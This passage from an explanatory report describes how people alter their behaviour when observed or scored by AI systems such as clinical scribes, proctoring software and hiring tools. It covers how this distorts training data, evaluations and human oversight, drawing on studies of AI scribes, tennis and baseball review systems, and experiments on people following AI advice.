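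The early rounds can reveal the baseline. In this example, raising the last estimate from 10 to 13 raised the next average from 13 to 13.9, an increase of 0.3 for each point added to the estimate. Subtracting 0.3 × 10 from the average of 13 gives a baseline of 10. This calculation is no longer possible once the estimates settle, because every round then looks the same. It also assumes that nothing else changed between the groups, so measuring a few people whom the software never scores would be a better check.

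### Company reports written for software

Companies know that investors use software to read their financial reports. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Cao, Jiang and colleagues studied the annual and quarterly reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They used download records to identify companies whose reports attracted many automated readers. These companies tended to file reports that software could process more easily, for instance with tables and numbers that were easier to extract.

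The companies also changed their wording. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, which investors' software could count to judge a report's tone. After that, companies with many automated readers used fewer of the listed words than companies with few. Cao and colleagues also looked at negative words from an older, general-purpose dictionary. If the companies had been doing better, they should have used fewer negative words from both lists, but the drop was concentrated in the words on the new one.

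These are measurements of what real companies did, and the timing is fairly convincing evidence that they were writing for the software. But nobody assigned automated readers at random, so other differences between the companies may explain part of the result.

The published list came close to telling companies the scoring rule, as in strategic classification. Suppose that before 2011, struggling companies used 20 listed words per thousand and healthy ones used 10, and a developer trained a model to treat anything above 15 as a warning. If struggling companies then cut their use to 14, the model would miss them. Retraining could lower the threshold to 12, but the model would then flag a healthy company that had always written frankly and used 13. A developer using reports from both periods should at least check whether the same words predict the same results before and after the list appeared.

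Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern in speech. Voice-analysis software rated managers as more positive and excited on investor calls at companies with more automated readers. A model trained on these calls to recognise confidence might instead learn how managers speak when they expect software to analyse their voices.

### Clinicians' edits as a training signal

When doctors correct an ambient scribe's drafts, they create pairs of drafts and finished notes that a developer could use to train the software to write more like the finished notes. But doctors edit for many reasons, and it is often unclear from the edit alone why a doctor made it.

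Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians in California about why they edited AI drafts. Seventeen described protecting the accuracy of the record, for example by correcting transcription errors. Twenty-five described edits for billing, legal protection or the correct degree of certainty, and 26 described making notes more professional or quicker to review. A developer therefore cannot assume that every edit corrects a mistake. The study does not show which reason is most common in a set of notes, because it counted clinicians rather than edits and relied on their own explanations.

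The table gives examples based on the interviews, with the lesson a model might draw from each.

| Edit | Reason | What a model might learn |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor removes a transplant from the patient's history | The transplant was the spouse's | To keep track of who is speaking |
| The doctor writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling it out | Legal protection if the diagnosis turns out differently | To express more doubt than the doctor did |
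| A surgeon adds how many weeks of physiotherapy the patient has had | The insurer requires it before approving an operation | To mention physiotherapy even if nobody discussed it |
| The doctor changes "black stool" to "melena" | Professional style | To replace the words people used |

The same edit can make a note more faithful to the conversation or less. One clinician said the software turned "possibly" into a definite statement, so a doctor who adds "likely" to the draft could be restoring a doubt they had expressed aloud. Another doctor might add the same word only for legal protection. A developer who wants the software to report conversations faithfully should compare edits with the audio and learn from those that bring the note closer to what people said. For software that writes notes for insurers, the billing edits may be what the developer needs.

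Much of this would happen without AI, since doctors wrote for insurers, lawyers and colleagues long before AI scribes existed. But doctors can also change how they speak because of the software. One clinician told Guo and colleagues that the draft presented a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician said explicitly that the tests were meant to confirm it. A doctor who has learned to say this will make fewer edits.

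Suppose a doctor makes 20 findings during a visit, says 10 of them aloud and types the other 10 into the software's draft. After a few months, the doctor says 15 aloud and types 5. The doctor now makes half as many additions, but the software has not improved. A developer who measured quality by counting edits would credit the software for the change in the doctor's behaviour. Running the old and new versions on the same recordings would show whether the software had changed.

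An unedited sentence is also weak evidence that the draft was right, because a busy doctor may miss an error or decide it is not worth fixing. Or the doctor may not have the information needed to spot it. If a patient kept quiet about drinking and the draft lists no alcohol problem, the doctor will probably leave that line alone. A developer who treats unedited text as correct would then train the software on that line as if the doctor had confirmed it.

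## What altered behaviour does to tests of AI systems

A hospital choosing an ambient scribe wants to know how often its notes are wrong, and universities and employers want similar figures for proctoring software and hiring tools. Testers can count every error correctly and still get a misleading figure. People may have helped the system by changing how they spoke or moved, the test data may leave out the occasions when the system does worst, or the note or rating that testers treat as correct may come from the same observed occasion as the system's output.

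### When people help the system

Kuhn advises clinicians who use a scribe to speak clearly, identify speakers when necessary and think about where the microphone is. Following this advice probably improves the notes, but a test of the scribe then measures the clinicians' skill as well as the software's.

Suppose a visit produces 20 findings that belong in the note, and the software writes down 95 per cent of those spoken aloud. A doctor who has learned to speak for the microphone says 18 of them, so the draft contains about 17. A newcomer says only 12, and the draft contains about 11. A hospital that tested the software with the first doctor would expect about three missing findings per note, but new users' notes would lack nearly nine. Testers who compared the drafts only with the recordings would miss this difference, because the software would score 95 per cent with both doctors.

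Test participants can be better prepared than later users. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (Murray, Ha and colleagues, 2026), six of the nine doctors had used an AI scribe before. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne, the vendor's representative trained staff one-to-one in the first week, and the researchers excluded that week's data. Excluding it gives a better estimate of use once staff know the tool, but leaves out many beginners' mistakes.

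Students and applicants can also improve an AI system's test results by changing their behaviour. Students who hold still to avoid flags give proctoring software fewer chances to raise a false alarm, so a test on them will underestimate the false-alarm rate for students who cannot hold still. Applicants who repeat the wording of a job advert make it easy for a hiring tool to find the required skills.

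If later users will behave as the test participants did, the test result is still a good forecast. A hospital that trains every doctor to speak in a way that suits the AI scribe should test the scribe with trained doctors.

### When the difficult occasions are missing

An AI scribe's measured error rate can fall without any change to the software if doctors switch it off in the visits where it makes errors most often. Suppose a scribe makes an error in 10 per cent of 800 routine visits and 30 per cent of 200 sensitive ones. If it is left on throughout, it makes 80 plus 60 errors in 1,000 visits, a rate of 14 per cent. If doctors switch the scribe off in half of the sensitive visits, testers see 80 plus 30 errors in 900 visits, and the measured rate is 12.2 per cent. If doctors switch it off in all the sensitive visits, the measured rate is 10 per cent.

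This can also make the worse of two products look better. Suppose a second clinic has a scribe that errs in 8 per cent of routine visits and 28 per cent of sensitive ones, and its doctors use it for every visit. Its measured error rate is 12 per cent. The first clinic's scribe errs more often in both kinds of visit, but its measured error rate is 10 per cent if doctors never use it for sensitive ones.

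Testers who know which visits were sensitive can partly correct for this. In the first example, they would see 30 errors in the 100 sensitive visits with the scribe on, apply that rate to all 200, and get back to an overall error rate of 14 per cent. But doctors may leave the scribe off for the hardest conversations. Some in Toronto do this by not mentioning it at very sensitive appointments. If the scribe would have made errors in 50 of the 100 visits it missed, the true overall rate would be 16 per cent.

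In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of selection in an emergency department at Stanford. Doctors could choose whether to use a scribe, and they used one at 18.2 per cent of the 10,344 visits analysed.

| Visits | Scribe used | Scribe not used |
|---|---|---|
| Second-highest level of urgency | 6.3% | 10.9% |
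| Arrived by ambulance | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| Admitted to hospital | 9.7% | 15.0% |
| Seen by video | 30.0% | 10.2% |

Doctors did not use the scribe at any of the eight visits with the highest level of urgency. The recorded visits were easier in some respects, but the reason is unclear from these figures. Some doctors may have found the scribe more convenient for video visits.

Preiksaitis and colleagues studied the time doctors spent on notes, and the selection had little effect on that measure. Doctors spent an average of 81 fewer seconds on notes for visits with the scribe, and adjusting for urgency, age and other recorded differences reduced this only to 73 seconds. The selection could affect an error rate more if errors are concentrated in the urgent visits. The adjustment also could not account for whether a patient had something embarrassing to discuss, because the data did not record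 it.

Doctors can also leave out difficult visits simply by forgetting to record them. Several of the Dutch doctors told van Linschoten and colleagues that they sometimes forgot to start the scribe, particularly in urgent or complex cases.

Exemptions have the same effect on tests of proctoring software. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of 950 students and 10 per cent of another 50 whose disabilities affect how they move or read. If the university exempts those 50, the measured rate of false flags falls from about 1.5 per cent to 1 per cent. Similarly, a test of a hiring tool leaves out applicants who withdrew when they learned that an AI would assess them.

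### When the yardstick comes from the same observed occasion

The Melbourne researchers collected three records of each visit: the transcript, the AI's draft and the note as the clinician corrected it. Comparing them can show what the software left out and what the clinician fixed. But the scribe was running during each visit, so anything a patient withheld because of it is missing from all three records.

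In the invented clinic from earlier, 60 of 100 heavy drinkers tell the doctor about their drinking when a scribe is on. If the software writes down 57 of those disclosures, it scores 95 per cent when checked against the transcripts but 57 per cent when checked against blood tests for heavy drinking. The first figure measures how faithfully the software records conversations, and the second measures how well its notes identify heavy drinkers.

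Comparing the AI's draft with a corrected note has another weakness, because the clinician starts from that draft. Any error the clinician misses stays in both versions and is counted as correct. A clinician who writes a separate note without seeing the draft avoids this problem, but the patient's silence would still affect both notes.

Human ratings can go wrong in the same way. If an applicant exaggerates because an AI is scoring the interview, a recruiter who later watches the recording rates the same exaggerated answers. The recruiter and the AI could then agree closely and both be wrong about the applicant's ability. Comparing their scores with the applicant's later performance at work would be a better test. Similarly, a reviewer's verdict is a poor check on proctoring software if the reviewer has seen the software's flags, which are often unreliable. The Dutch test of Proctorio had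 a better check because the researchers had told some of the students to cheat.

### Surveys of patients after the visit

Health systems also evaluate AI scribes by asking patients about them. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,202 Stanford patients whose doctors had used a scribe between May and July 2025. Of these, 70.1 per cent found the scribe helpful and 73.6 per cent wanted the same provider to use it again.

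These are stated opinions about the tool, and the survey had no questions on privacy, trust or communication with the clinician. A patient could have found the scribe helpful because the doctor typed less, and still not have mentioned a drinking problem. Some patients in the NYU Langone survey were comfortable with a scribe but expected to censor themselves.

The survey also missed the patients most likely to object, those who declined the scribe, because it went only to people whose visit included it. Shah and colleagues did not have the response rate. If, for example, 10,000 patients received the survey and half of those who did not respond had found the scribe helpful, 54 per cent of all 10,000 would have found it helpful.

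Of the respondents, 59.8 per cent were aged 70 or over and only 33 were under 30. A percentage based on 33 people could easily be 16 points too high or too low. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a student would feel discussing drugs or sexual health in front of a scribe.

One result relates indirectly to how candid patients were. Clinicians had to tell patients about the recording, and patients could refuse it, yet 18.9 per cent of respondents did not want the scribe at a future visit. Some patients had therefore accepted the scribe without being happy with it. The survey had no question about their reasons, which may have been unrelated to what they said during the visit.

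The Stanford survey had no comparison group. A randomised trial can provide one by comparing patients whose doctors had a scribe with those whose doctors did not. UCLA's *AI Scribe Patient Experience Study* (2025) describes a plan to make this comparison among patients of the doctors in UCLA's earlier trial. The study's ISRCTN entry lists it as completed but gives no results.

UCLA planned to use 749 surveys, about 2 per cent of the 36,235 eligible visits and roughly three per doctor. Patients rated whether the doctor explained things clearly, listened carefully, showed respect for what they said and spent enough time with them. A doctor who no longer has to type might listen better and earn a higher rating, even from a patient who disclosed less.

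The plan compares patients according to their doctor's assigned group, whether or not the scribe was on at their visit. This stops doctors from biasing the result by choosing easy visits for the scribe, but it also makes any effect of the scribe look smaller. In the original trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, doctors used the two scribes at only 33.5 and 29.5 per cent of visits. If having the scribe on lowered a patient's rating by three points out of 100, the average for the scribe groups would fall by only about one point, a difference that could easily go undetected with 749 surveys.

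Finding no difference would therefore be weak evidence that patients spoke as freely as before. Van Linschoten and colleagues found no significant change in how patients rated communication or barriers to it after Dutch doctors started using an AI scribe, but most of the patients they interviewed had not noticed the microphone.

### Acted consultations and fixed recordings

Testers can avoid differences between visits by giving every system the same recording. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises an *Annals of Internal Medicine* study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from audio recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher for all five visits. The gap was especially large for a patient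 with back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI averaged 20.3, according to The Hospitalist.

According to NEJM Clinician, the recordings also included two visits with accented speech, one with background noise, and one in which both speakers wore masks. A doctor in an ordinary clinic might have left the scribe off in some of these difficult conditions, so the test covered cases that data from real use could miss.

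This is a fair comparison of note-writing because every writer heard the same words, but it is less informative about a real clinic. The clinicians could not see the patient, but they also did not have to examine anyone while taking notes. The AI notes were unedited drafts, which a doctor would normally correct.

A fixed recording also removes any effect of the scribe on the patient. The table extends the invented example of 100 heavy drinkers, assuming that a doctor typing notes captures 75 per cent of the drinkers' disclosures and a scribe captures 95 per cent.

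| How the note is made | Patients who mention heavy drinking | Notes that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor types during a private visit | 80 | 60 |
| A scribe writes from recordings in which actors speak as patients would in private | 80 | 76 |
| A scribe listens to real patients | 60 | 57 |

A test on the acted recordings would predict that buying the scribe adds 16 mentions of heavy drinking, but using it would reduce the number of mentions by three. The test would still correctly show that the scribe records a larger share of what people say.

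Live simulations bring the doctor's reactions back into the test, but not a real patient's. In the Toronto study by Murray and colleagues, members of the evaluation team played the patients, including one with acid reflux and a gambling addiction. A real patient might hide the gambling from a scribe, but the person playing the part had no reason to.

In the visits without a scribe, the software still ran in the background while the doctors typed their own notes, and four cameras filmed the room. This matters little for timing how long doctors type, which was the study's purpose, but it would rule out using those visits as a baseline for how candidly people speak.

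Results from simulations can also differ from real use for reasons other than reactivity. In the Toronto simulation, documentation took 69.1 per cent less time with the scribe, saving nearly four minutes a visit, compared with 73 seconds in the Stanford emergency department. But the Toronto figure excluded time spent reading the AI's draft, and the doctors did not have their usual typing shortcuts. The visits as a whole were not significantly shorter.

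Developers may also behave differently when they know about a test. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how a provincial agency tested AI scribes before approving 20 vendors. The agency sent all vendors the same two simulated recordings and let them produce the notes offline. Vendors had to attest that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor warned that they could have processed a recording several times. If a scribe misses a key detail in 40 per cent of attempts, a vendor who submits the best of three attempts will miss it about 6 per cent of the time.

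There is no evidence that any vendor did this, and the submitted notes contained errors. Twelve of the 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine invented information. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. Those details were in the recordings, so they were missing because the software left them out, not because anyone withheld them.

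Simulations do not always overstate how well the software performs. The notes in *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* had an average quality score of 36.2, lower than researchers have reported for scribes in clinical use. Doctors in real clinics can choose suitable visits and learn to adapt their speech to the microphone, which would produce such a gap. But the study used challenging scenarios as a stress test, so the gap does not show how much either habit helps.

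### What a test report should state

Readers can judge these problems only if the testers report the conditions as well as the error rate. A report on a scribe should give:

- what patients and clinicians knew about the recording, when they learned it, and whether they knew that it was part of a test;
- how long the clinicians had used the system, and whether anyone had taught them to speak for it;
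- how many visits were eligible, and at how many the clinician did not offer the system, the patient refused it, or someone forgot it, paused it or switched it off;
- error rates for each kind of visit, along with the number of eligible visits of that kind;
- who produced the yardstick, whether they had seen the system's output, and whether the AI was also listening when the yardstick was made;
- whether the comparison visits had no recording at all or a recorder running in the background;
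- for acted visits, who played the patients, whether the doctor spoke as if using a scribe, and how many attempts the developer could make.

Reports on proctoring software and hiring tools need the same kind of information, including what candidates thought would count against them and how many were exempt or withdrew.

Testers can report much of this in a few sentences. In the example with the 12.2 per cent error rate, they could write that doctors used the scribe at all 800 routine visits and at 100 of the 200 sensitive ones, that every patient heard a spoken explanation first, and that the scribe made errors in 80 routine and 30 sensitive visits. A reader could then work out the 14 per cent and would know that it depends on a guess about the 100 unrecorded visits.

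## What altered behaviour does to human oversight

Organisations often rely on people to catch an AI's mistakes. A doctor signs the scribe's draft, a proctor confirms or rejects a flag, and a recruiter makes the final decision after an AI interview. Reactivity can weaken this oversight in three ways. People may withhold something from the AI, so it is missing from the record the overseer uses. Overseers may also decide differently because software logs their decisions or someone reviews them. And if the organisation judges the AI against those decisions, a change in the overseers can look like a change in the AI.

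### Overseers who see only the record

Suppose an AI reads consultation transcripts and recommends patients for alcohol counselling, and a nurse checks its recommendations against the transcripts. In the invented clinic from earlier, 60 of 100 heavy drinkers mention their drinking when a scribe is on. The AI recommends 54 of them, and the nurse adds the 6 it missed. The nurse has corrected every mistake the transcripts could reveal, but 40 heavy drinkers still aren't offered counselling, including 20 who would have told the doctor about their drinking with the scribe off.

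A second nurse reading the same transcripts would probably agree with the first, and the clinic might take this as a sign that its oversight works. Unlike the nurses, the doctor was in the room and may have noticed a patient hesitate.

People may also keep quiet about the AI itself. A warehouse worker who thinks the scheduling software sets unsafe targets may not say so in a chat their employer monitors. A manager who searches those chats for complaints could then conclude that the software works well.

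### Line calls in tennis

Professional tennis has produced detailed data on how people make decisions when a machine may overrule them. Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct where a ball landed, with a reported average error of 3.6 mm for a ball 67 mm wide. In March 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge officials' line calls. Officials make their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result. If a player challenges, a stadium screen shows where the ball landed, and Hawk-Eye's result replaces a wrong call. Players get two or three challenges per set and lose one only if the official was right.

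Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' initial calls in 109 men's matches without Hawk-Eye review and 589 with it. Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could check calls in both sets of matches against the same independent record, including calls that nobody challenged. They inferred the officials' calls mainly from what happened next. If a player hit the ball out but won the point, for example, the officials must have called it in. They used records of challenges to identify the calls that Hawk-Eye had overturned.

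Without review, officials wrongly called "in" about 25 per cent of the balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, this rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjustment for differences such as ball speed and score. The rate of mistaken "out" calls on balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line was 4.1 percentage points lower with review.

Neither change is conclusive alone, because both 95% confidence intervals include zero (−0.1 to 16.3 points for the rise and −11.4 to 4.0 for the fall). Comparing the two sides of the line directly gives stronger evidence. The change just outside the line exceeded the average change in the first 40 mm inside it by 14.5 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 25.9. Officials had become more willing to call close balls in, so they wrongly called more balls in and fewer out.

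Overall accuracy did not clearly change. Within 100 mm of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, with a standard error of 0.8. The study therefore found no sign that officials took less care because Hawk-Eye would catch their mistakes. But on the hardest calls, serves landing within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 points from about 32 per cent.

Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and nearly all the matches without it were played earlier. When Almog and colleagues compared only events they had observed both with and without review, the 14.5-point difference shrank to 10.2 and was no longer significant. They also could not identify individual officials, but a leading official from the time said that the pool of umpires, their training and their instructions did not change substantially.

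### Why officials may have called more balls in

Almog and colleagues suggest that officials wanted to avoid having "out" calls overturned, because those reversals are more contentious. If Hawk-Eye shows during a rally that a ball called in was really out, the challenger wins the point. But a mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire must judge whether the other player could have returned the ball, and either award the point or replay it. Players can dispute that decision too.

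A wish to avoid public reversals would not explain the shift towards calling more balls in. In matches with review, challenges corrected 33.8 per cent of mistaken "in" calls within 100 mm of the line but only 21.6 per cent of mistaken "out" calls, so officials who only wanted fewer reversals would have had a reason to call fewer balls in.

After Hawk-Eye overturned an "in" or "out" call, officials also became less likely to make the same call on later close balls. The reaction was about 9 percentage points larger per reversal when the overturned call was "out". This fits the proposed explanation, although the reversals were not random because players chose which calls to challenge.

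Learning could also explain part of the change. Without review, officials made 8.3 mistaken "out" calls and 5.6 mistaken "in" calls per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line. With review, the figures were 6.3 and 6.2. Officials who had learned from Hawk-Eye that they called too many balls out would have shifted in the same direction, whether or not they minded the arguments.

### What the response does to the value of review

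If a tournament organiser decides whether to buy such a system by calculating how many of the officials' existing mistakes it would correct, the calculation leaves out the change in the officials' own calls. The table, based on figures from Almog and colleagues, shows the difference this change makes for every 100 calls within 100 mm of the line.

| Mistakes per 100 close calls | Mistaken "in" calls | Mistaken "out" calls | Total |
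|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Left after review, if officials had called as before | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| Left after review, given how officials actually called | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

If all mistakes cost the same and correcting them costs nothing extra, review is worth more than an organiser would think if they assumed officials still called as before. It removes 4.9 mistakes per 100 close calls, rather than the 3.7 expected under that assumption, which would justify spending about 32 per cent more on it. If review costs $50,000 per court each week and there are 625 close calls, it would pay for itself if each mistake cost at least $1,645. The organiser would put that threshold at $2,174.

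The change in behaviour can also make review less valuable. It leaves 0.4 more mistaken "in" calls per 100 and 1.6 fewer mistaken "out" calls. If a remaining "in" mistake does more than about four times as much harm as a remaining "out" mistake, the extra "in" mistakes outweigh the benefit, and the organiser should spend less on review than the simple calculation suggests.

The 32 per cent figure is an illustration, not a precise estimate. It comes from unadjusted error rates and depends on a drop in officials' total mistakes that was no longer statistically clear after adjustment.

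Hawk-Eye checks tennis officials, who do not oversee it. The closest equivalent in AI oversight would be a second system that checks a person's decisions to accept or override the first. Hawk-Eye is also almost always right, whereas an overseer could reasonably dispute a less accurate system. Finally, the tennis study measures a response to review in general, so it cannot show whether officials would have reacted differently to a human reviewer. The captioning experiment did make that comparison, for workers awaiting a grade.

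The results suggest looking at which mistakes reviewers make as well as how many. Suppose a bank audits the staff who check an AI's loan decisions, and a wrongly refused loan leads to an awkward appeal. Staff may then approve more loans. If a bad loan costs ten times as much as a wrongful refusal, the bank could lose money even though its staff make fewer mistakes.

### Balls and strikes in baseball

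Major League Baseball introduced a similar form of review in 2026. When a batter does not swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball otherwise. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and an automated system makes the final decision. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to August 2026. As in tennis, the officials mainly changed where they set the boundary, in this case between balls and strikes. In 2026 the zone in which umpires called strikes shrank by more than the trend of earlier seasons predicted. But the boundary was no sharper than the trend predicted, so umpires had not become noticeably better at telling balls from strikes.

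For the most common type of fastball, umpires wrongly called strikes on 25.0 per cent of pitches just outside the zone in 2026, down from an average of 41.9 per cent in 2015–25. They wrongly called balls on 15.4 per cent of pitches just inside the zone, almost unchanged from 15.3 per cent. For changeups, which are slower, that rate rose from 13.3 to 18.1 per cent.

The league changed the definition of the strike zone in the same season, so nobody can tell how much of this was a response to review. Lee and colleagues also measured every season against the 2026 zone, so some of the earlier "mistakes" may have been correct under the definition used at the time.

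Umpires' reactions to individual challenges provide weaker but more specific evidence. After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger strike zone at that edge for the rest of the game, compared with umpires whose calls it had upheld. The opposite reaction, after it changed a strike to a ball, was not significant. Neither reaction was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect. If people overseeing an AI react in the same way, their decisions could depend on how recently someone corrected them.

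Umpires may also respond to the mere threat of a challenge. Almog and colleagues summarise a study by Michopoulos and colleagues (2026), which found that uneven pressure from possible challenges can shift umpires' threshold for calling strikes within a game.

### When others can see how often someone follows an AI

People who can accept or override an AI's advice may also worry about how their choice reflects on them. Almog (2025) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* by hiring 450 American freelancers through Upwork to identify objects in 50 blurred pictures. After each answer, they saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85 per cent of the time, which was better than any of them managed alone.

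A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and the scores affected who got a second job at double the pay. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist saw only how accurate their final answers were. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's suggestion.

| Average result | Switching hidden from the specialist | Switching visible to the specialist |
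|---|---|---|
| Pictures on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switches when the AI disagreed with the worker | 64% | 56% |
| Correct final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers followed the AI less when the specialist could see whether they did, and they made more mistakes. They did not get better at spotting bad advice. Their accuracy fell about as much as in Almog's simulation of workers who rejected the same amount of additional advice at random.

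All the workers knew that the specialist had to judge them only on how accurate they would be in another round of the same task with the same AI. Half of those whose switching was visible also heard that the specialist already knew about their good record on Upwork, but they behaved like the others.

The workers' fears had some basis. When some returned for the second job, Almog asked them to rate other workers and paid them more if they picked accurate ones. The raters marked people down for relying on the AI, and three additional switches lowered a rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

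In a smaller experiment, participants' use of the AI could not affect their future work. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, recruited 220 people for the same kind of task and paid a bonus only for accuracy. Everyone had a short video call with a researcher afterwards, but half knew that the researcher would also spend a minute or two comparing their use of the AI with the average. That half switched to the AI's answer on 4.5 percentage points fewer pictures, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower, apparently because they expected a stranger to comment on their choices.

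Both experiments measured behaviour, and random assignment makes the cause fairly clear. But the observer was a person reading a record of the choices, so neither result is specific to AI. The software also recorded every choice in all groups, so the experiments measured the effect of who would see the log, not of logging itself.

In other settings, people may feel safer following the AI. Almog and colleagues describe a study by Albright (2026) in which lenient bail recommendations influenced judges even when the information about the defendant's risk was the same, possibly because a judge who follows a recommendation bears less of the blame if the decision turns out badly. Almog and colleagues also discuss an earlier study by Angelova and colleagues, which found that judges used algorithmic recommendations differently when they faced more public scrutiny. However, that scrutiny varied with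 the timing of re-election, so the judges' incentives changed too.

These studies provide little evidence about the people who approve or override AI output in hospitals, banks or courts. None of them compares overseers whose choices are logged with overseers whose choices are not. The experiments with blurred pictures come closest, but nobody in them was responsible for preventing serious harm. The direction of the effect probably depends on whether an overseer expects more trouble for following the AI or for overriding it.

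### Logged decisions as a standard for the AI

Organisations may judge an AI by how often people accept its output. This would have been misleading in the Upwork experiment, because workers accepted the AI's answers less often when the specialist could see whether they did. A manager comparing the two groups' logs might conclude that the observed group had a worse AI, although both groups used the same one.

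Treating people's final answers as correct would cause a similar error. The AI's true accuracy was 85 per cent, but its answers matched the workers' final answers on about 83 per cent of pictures when switching was hidden and 79 per cent when it was visible. The workers' final answers were also less accurate than the AI's, so retraining the AI on them, as some developers might do with clinicians' edits to draft notes, could make it worse.

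Overseers can also make an AI look better than it is. Suppose 100 of an AI's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The organisation then starts requiring a written reason for every override but not for approvals, so the reviewer overrides less often.

| | No reason required | Written reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides | 70 | 40 |
| Correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides | 30 | 10 |
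| Override rate | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations that take effect | 30 | 60 |

Judging by the log, the AI appears to make half as many mistakes as before, but twice as many of its mistakes now take effect. If the organisation had planned to reduce human review once the override rate fell to 5 per cent, it would do so just when review had become less effective.

These figures are invented, but the tennis study gives a reason to expect something similar, because officials seem to have avoided the call that caused more trouble when reversed. Without an independent record of ball positions, the researchers could have counted reversals but not the mistakes that nobody challenged.

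A log of reversals is also a selected sample. Blum's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports that the baseball system overturned 54 per cent of challenged calls in its first season. Players had a reason to challenge the calls they thought were wrong, and in the data that Lee and colleagues used to study their decisions, they challenged only about 5 per cent of the calls they could have. The 54 per cent figure therefore does not show that umpires got half of all their calls wrong.

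Players also left many wrong calls unchallenged. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, the batting side challenged it only about 19 to 30 per cent of the time, and the fielding side about 31 to 65 per cent. A developer who assumed that every unchallenged call was correct would therefore accept many of the umpires' mistakes, especially those only a batter had reason to challenge.

Finally, the standard for judging people's accuracy can change. Umpire Scorecards, a website that rates baseball umpires, explains in *Automated Balls and Strikes* that it now judges them against the automated zone and no longer allows for uncertainty about very close pitches. It expects to count about 1.5 more mistakes per 100 pitches as a result. Because the site left its older ratings unchanged, a chart of accuracy from 2025 to 2026 could show umpires getting worse even if they made the same calls.

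## Reducing the change and correcting the data

Anyone collecting data with an AI observer should first decide whether they want it to change people's behaviour. Making students less aware of proctoring software would defeat its purpose. But when a researcher records consultations to learn how patients ordinarily talk, any change the recording causes in what they say is an error in the data.

The same recording may have to serve both purposes. A haulage company might install cameras to stop drivers using their phones, then sell the footage to a developer who wants to know how people usually drive. The developer would need a separate measure of how much the cameras changed the driving, which is much easier to arrange before the cameras go in.

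### Changing how the data are collected

Patients care a lot about who can hear a recording. Of the 103 NYU Langone patients, 101 told Lawrence and colleagues that knowing who had access mattered to their decision to consent, and 61 did not want the software's vendor to have their data. For *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) asked 55 patients at a British fracture clinic what would make them more comfortable with a scribe. Assurances about data protection got the most votes, 23.

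These answers are a reason to delete recordings early and let few people hear them, but they are stated preferences, and neither survey tested whether such limits lead patients to say more. The limits also have to cover the vendor. Van Alstin (2026), in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reports a lawsuit claiming that Dayton Children's Hospital let its scribe vendor take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products. A promise that only the doctor will listen may not reassure a patient who has read about such a case.

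Deleting the audio early makes errors harder to find. Gerke and Simon (2025) point out in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* that doctors then have only their memory to check a transcript against. A clinic could keep the audio of a small random sample of visits, with separate consent, until someone has compared it with the transcripts. Patients may have no right to hear these recordings. According to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, a Washington judge likened exam-room audio to handwritten notes. A clinic can still give patients access, and 17 of the 55 British patients said being able to review the notes would make them more comfortable.

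A visible pause control lets people say something off the record without refusing the whole recording. Lawrence and colleagues propose a similar option for patients, such as accepting the scribe for routine visits but not for mental health assessments. They did not test this option, and the news reports about Meta's pause control do not show what effect it had.

People will tend to pause a recording at the most sensitive moments, so a pause control introduces selection bias. For the analyst, this is usually better than withholding, because a log can show that four minutes are missing but not that a patient decided to leave something unsaid. A patient who pauses the recording can also still tell the doctor. Ideally, patients would press the button themselves, since asking the doctor to stop recording signals that something embarrassing is coming.

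The video interview experiment supports telling job applicants how the AI will assess them, because those who knew behaved as authentically as those who expected a human. But people can tailor their behaviour to published criteria, as companies seem to have done with the published list of negative words. An employer might reduce this risk by naming the qualities it wants but not the exact phrases that earn points, though the experiment did not test how much detail is too much.

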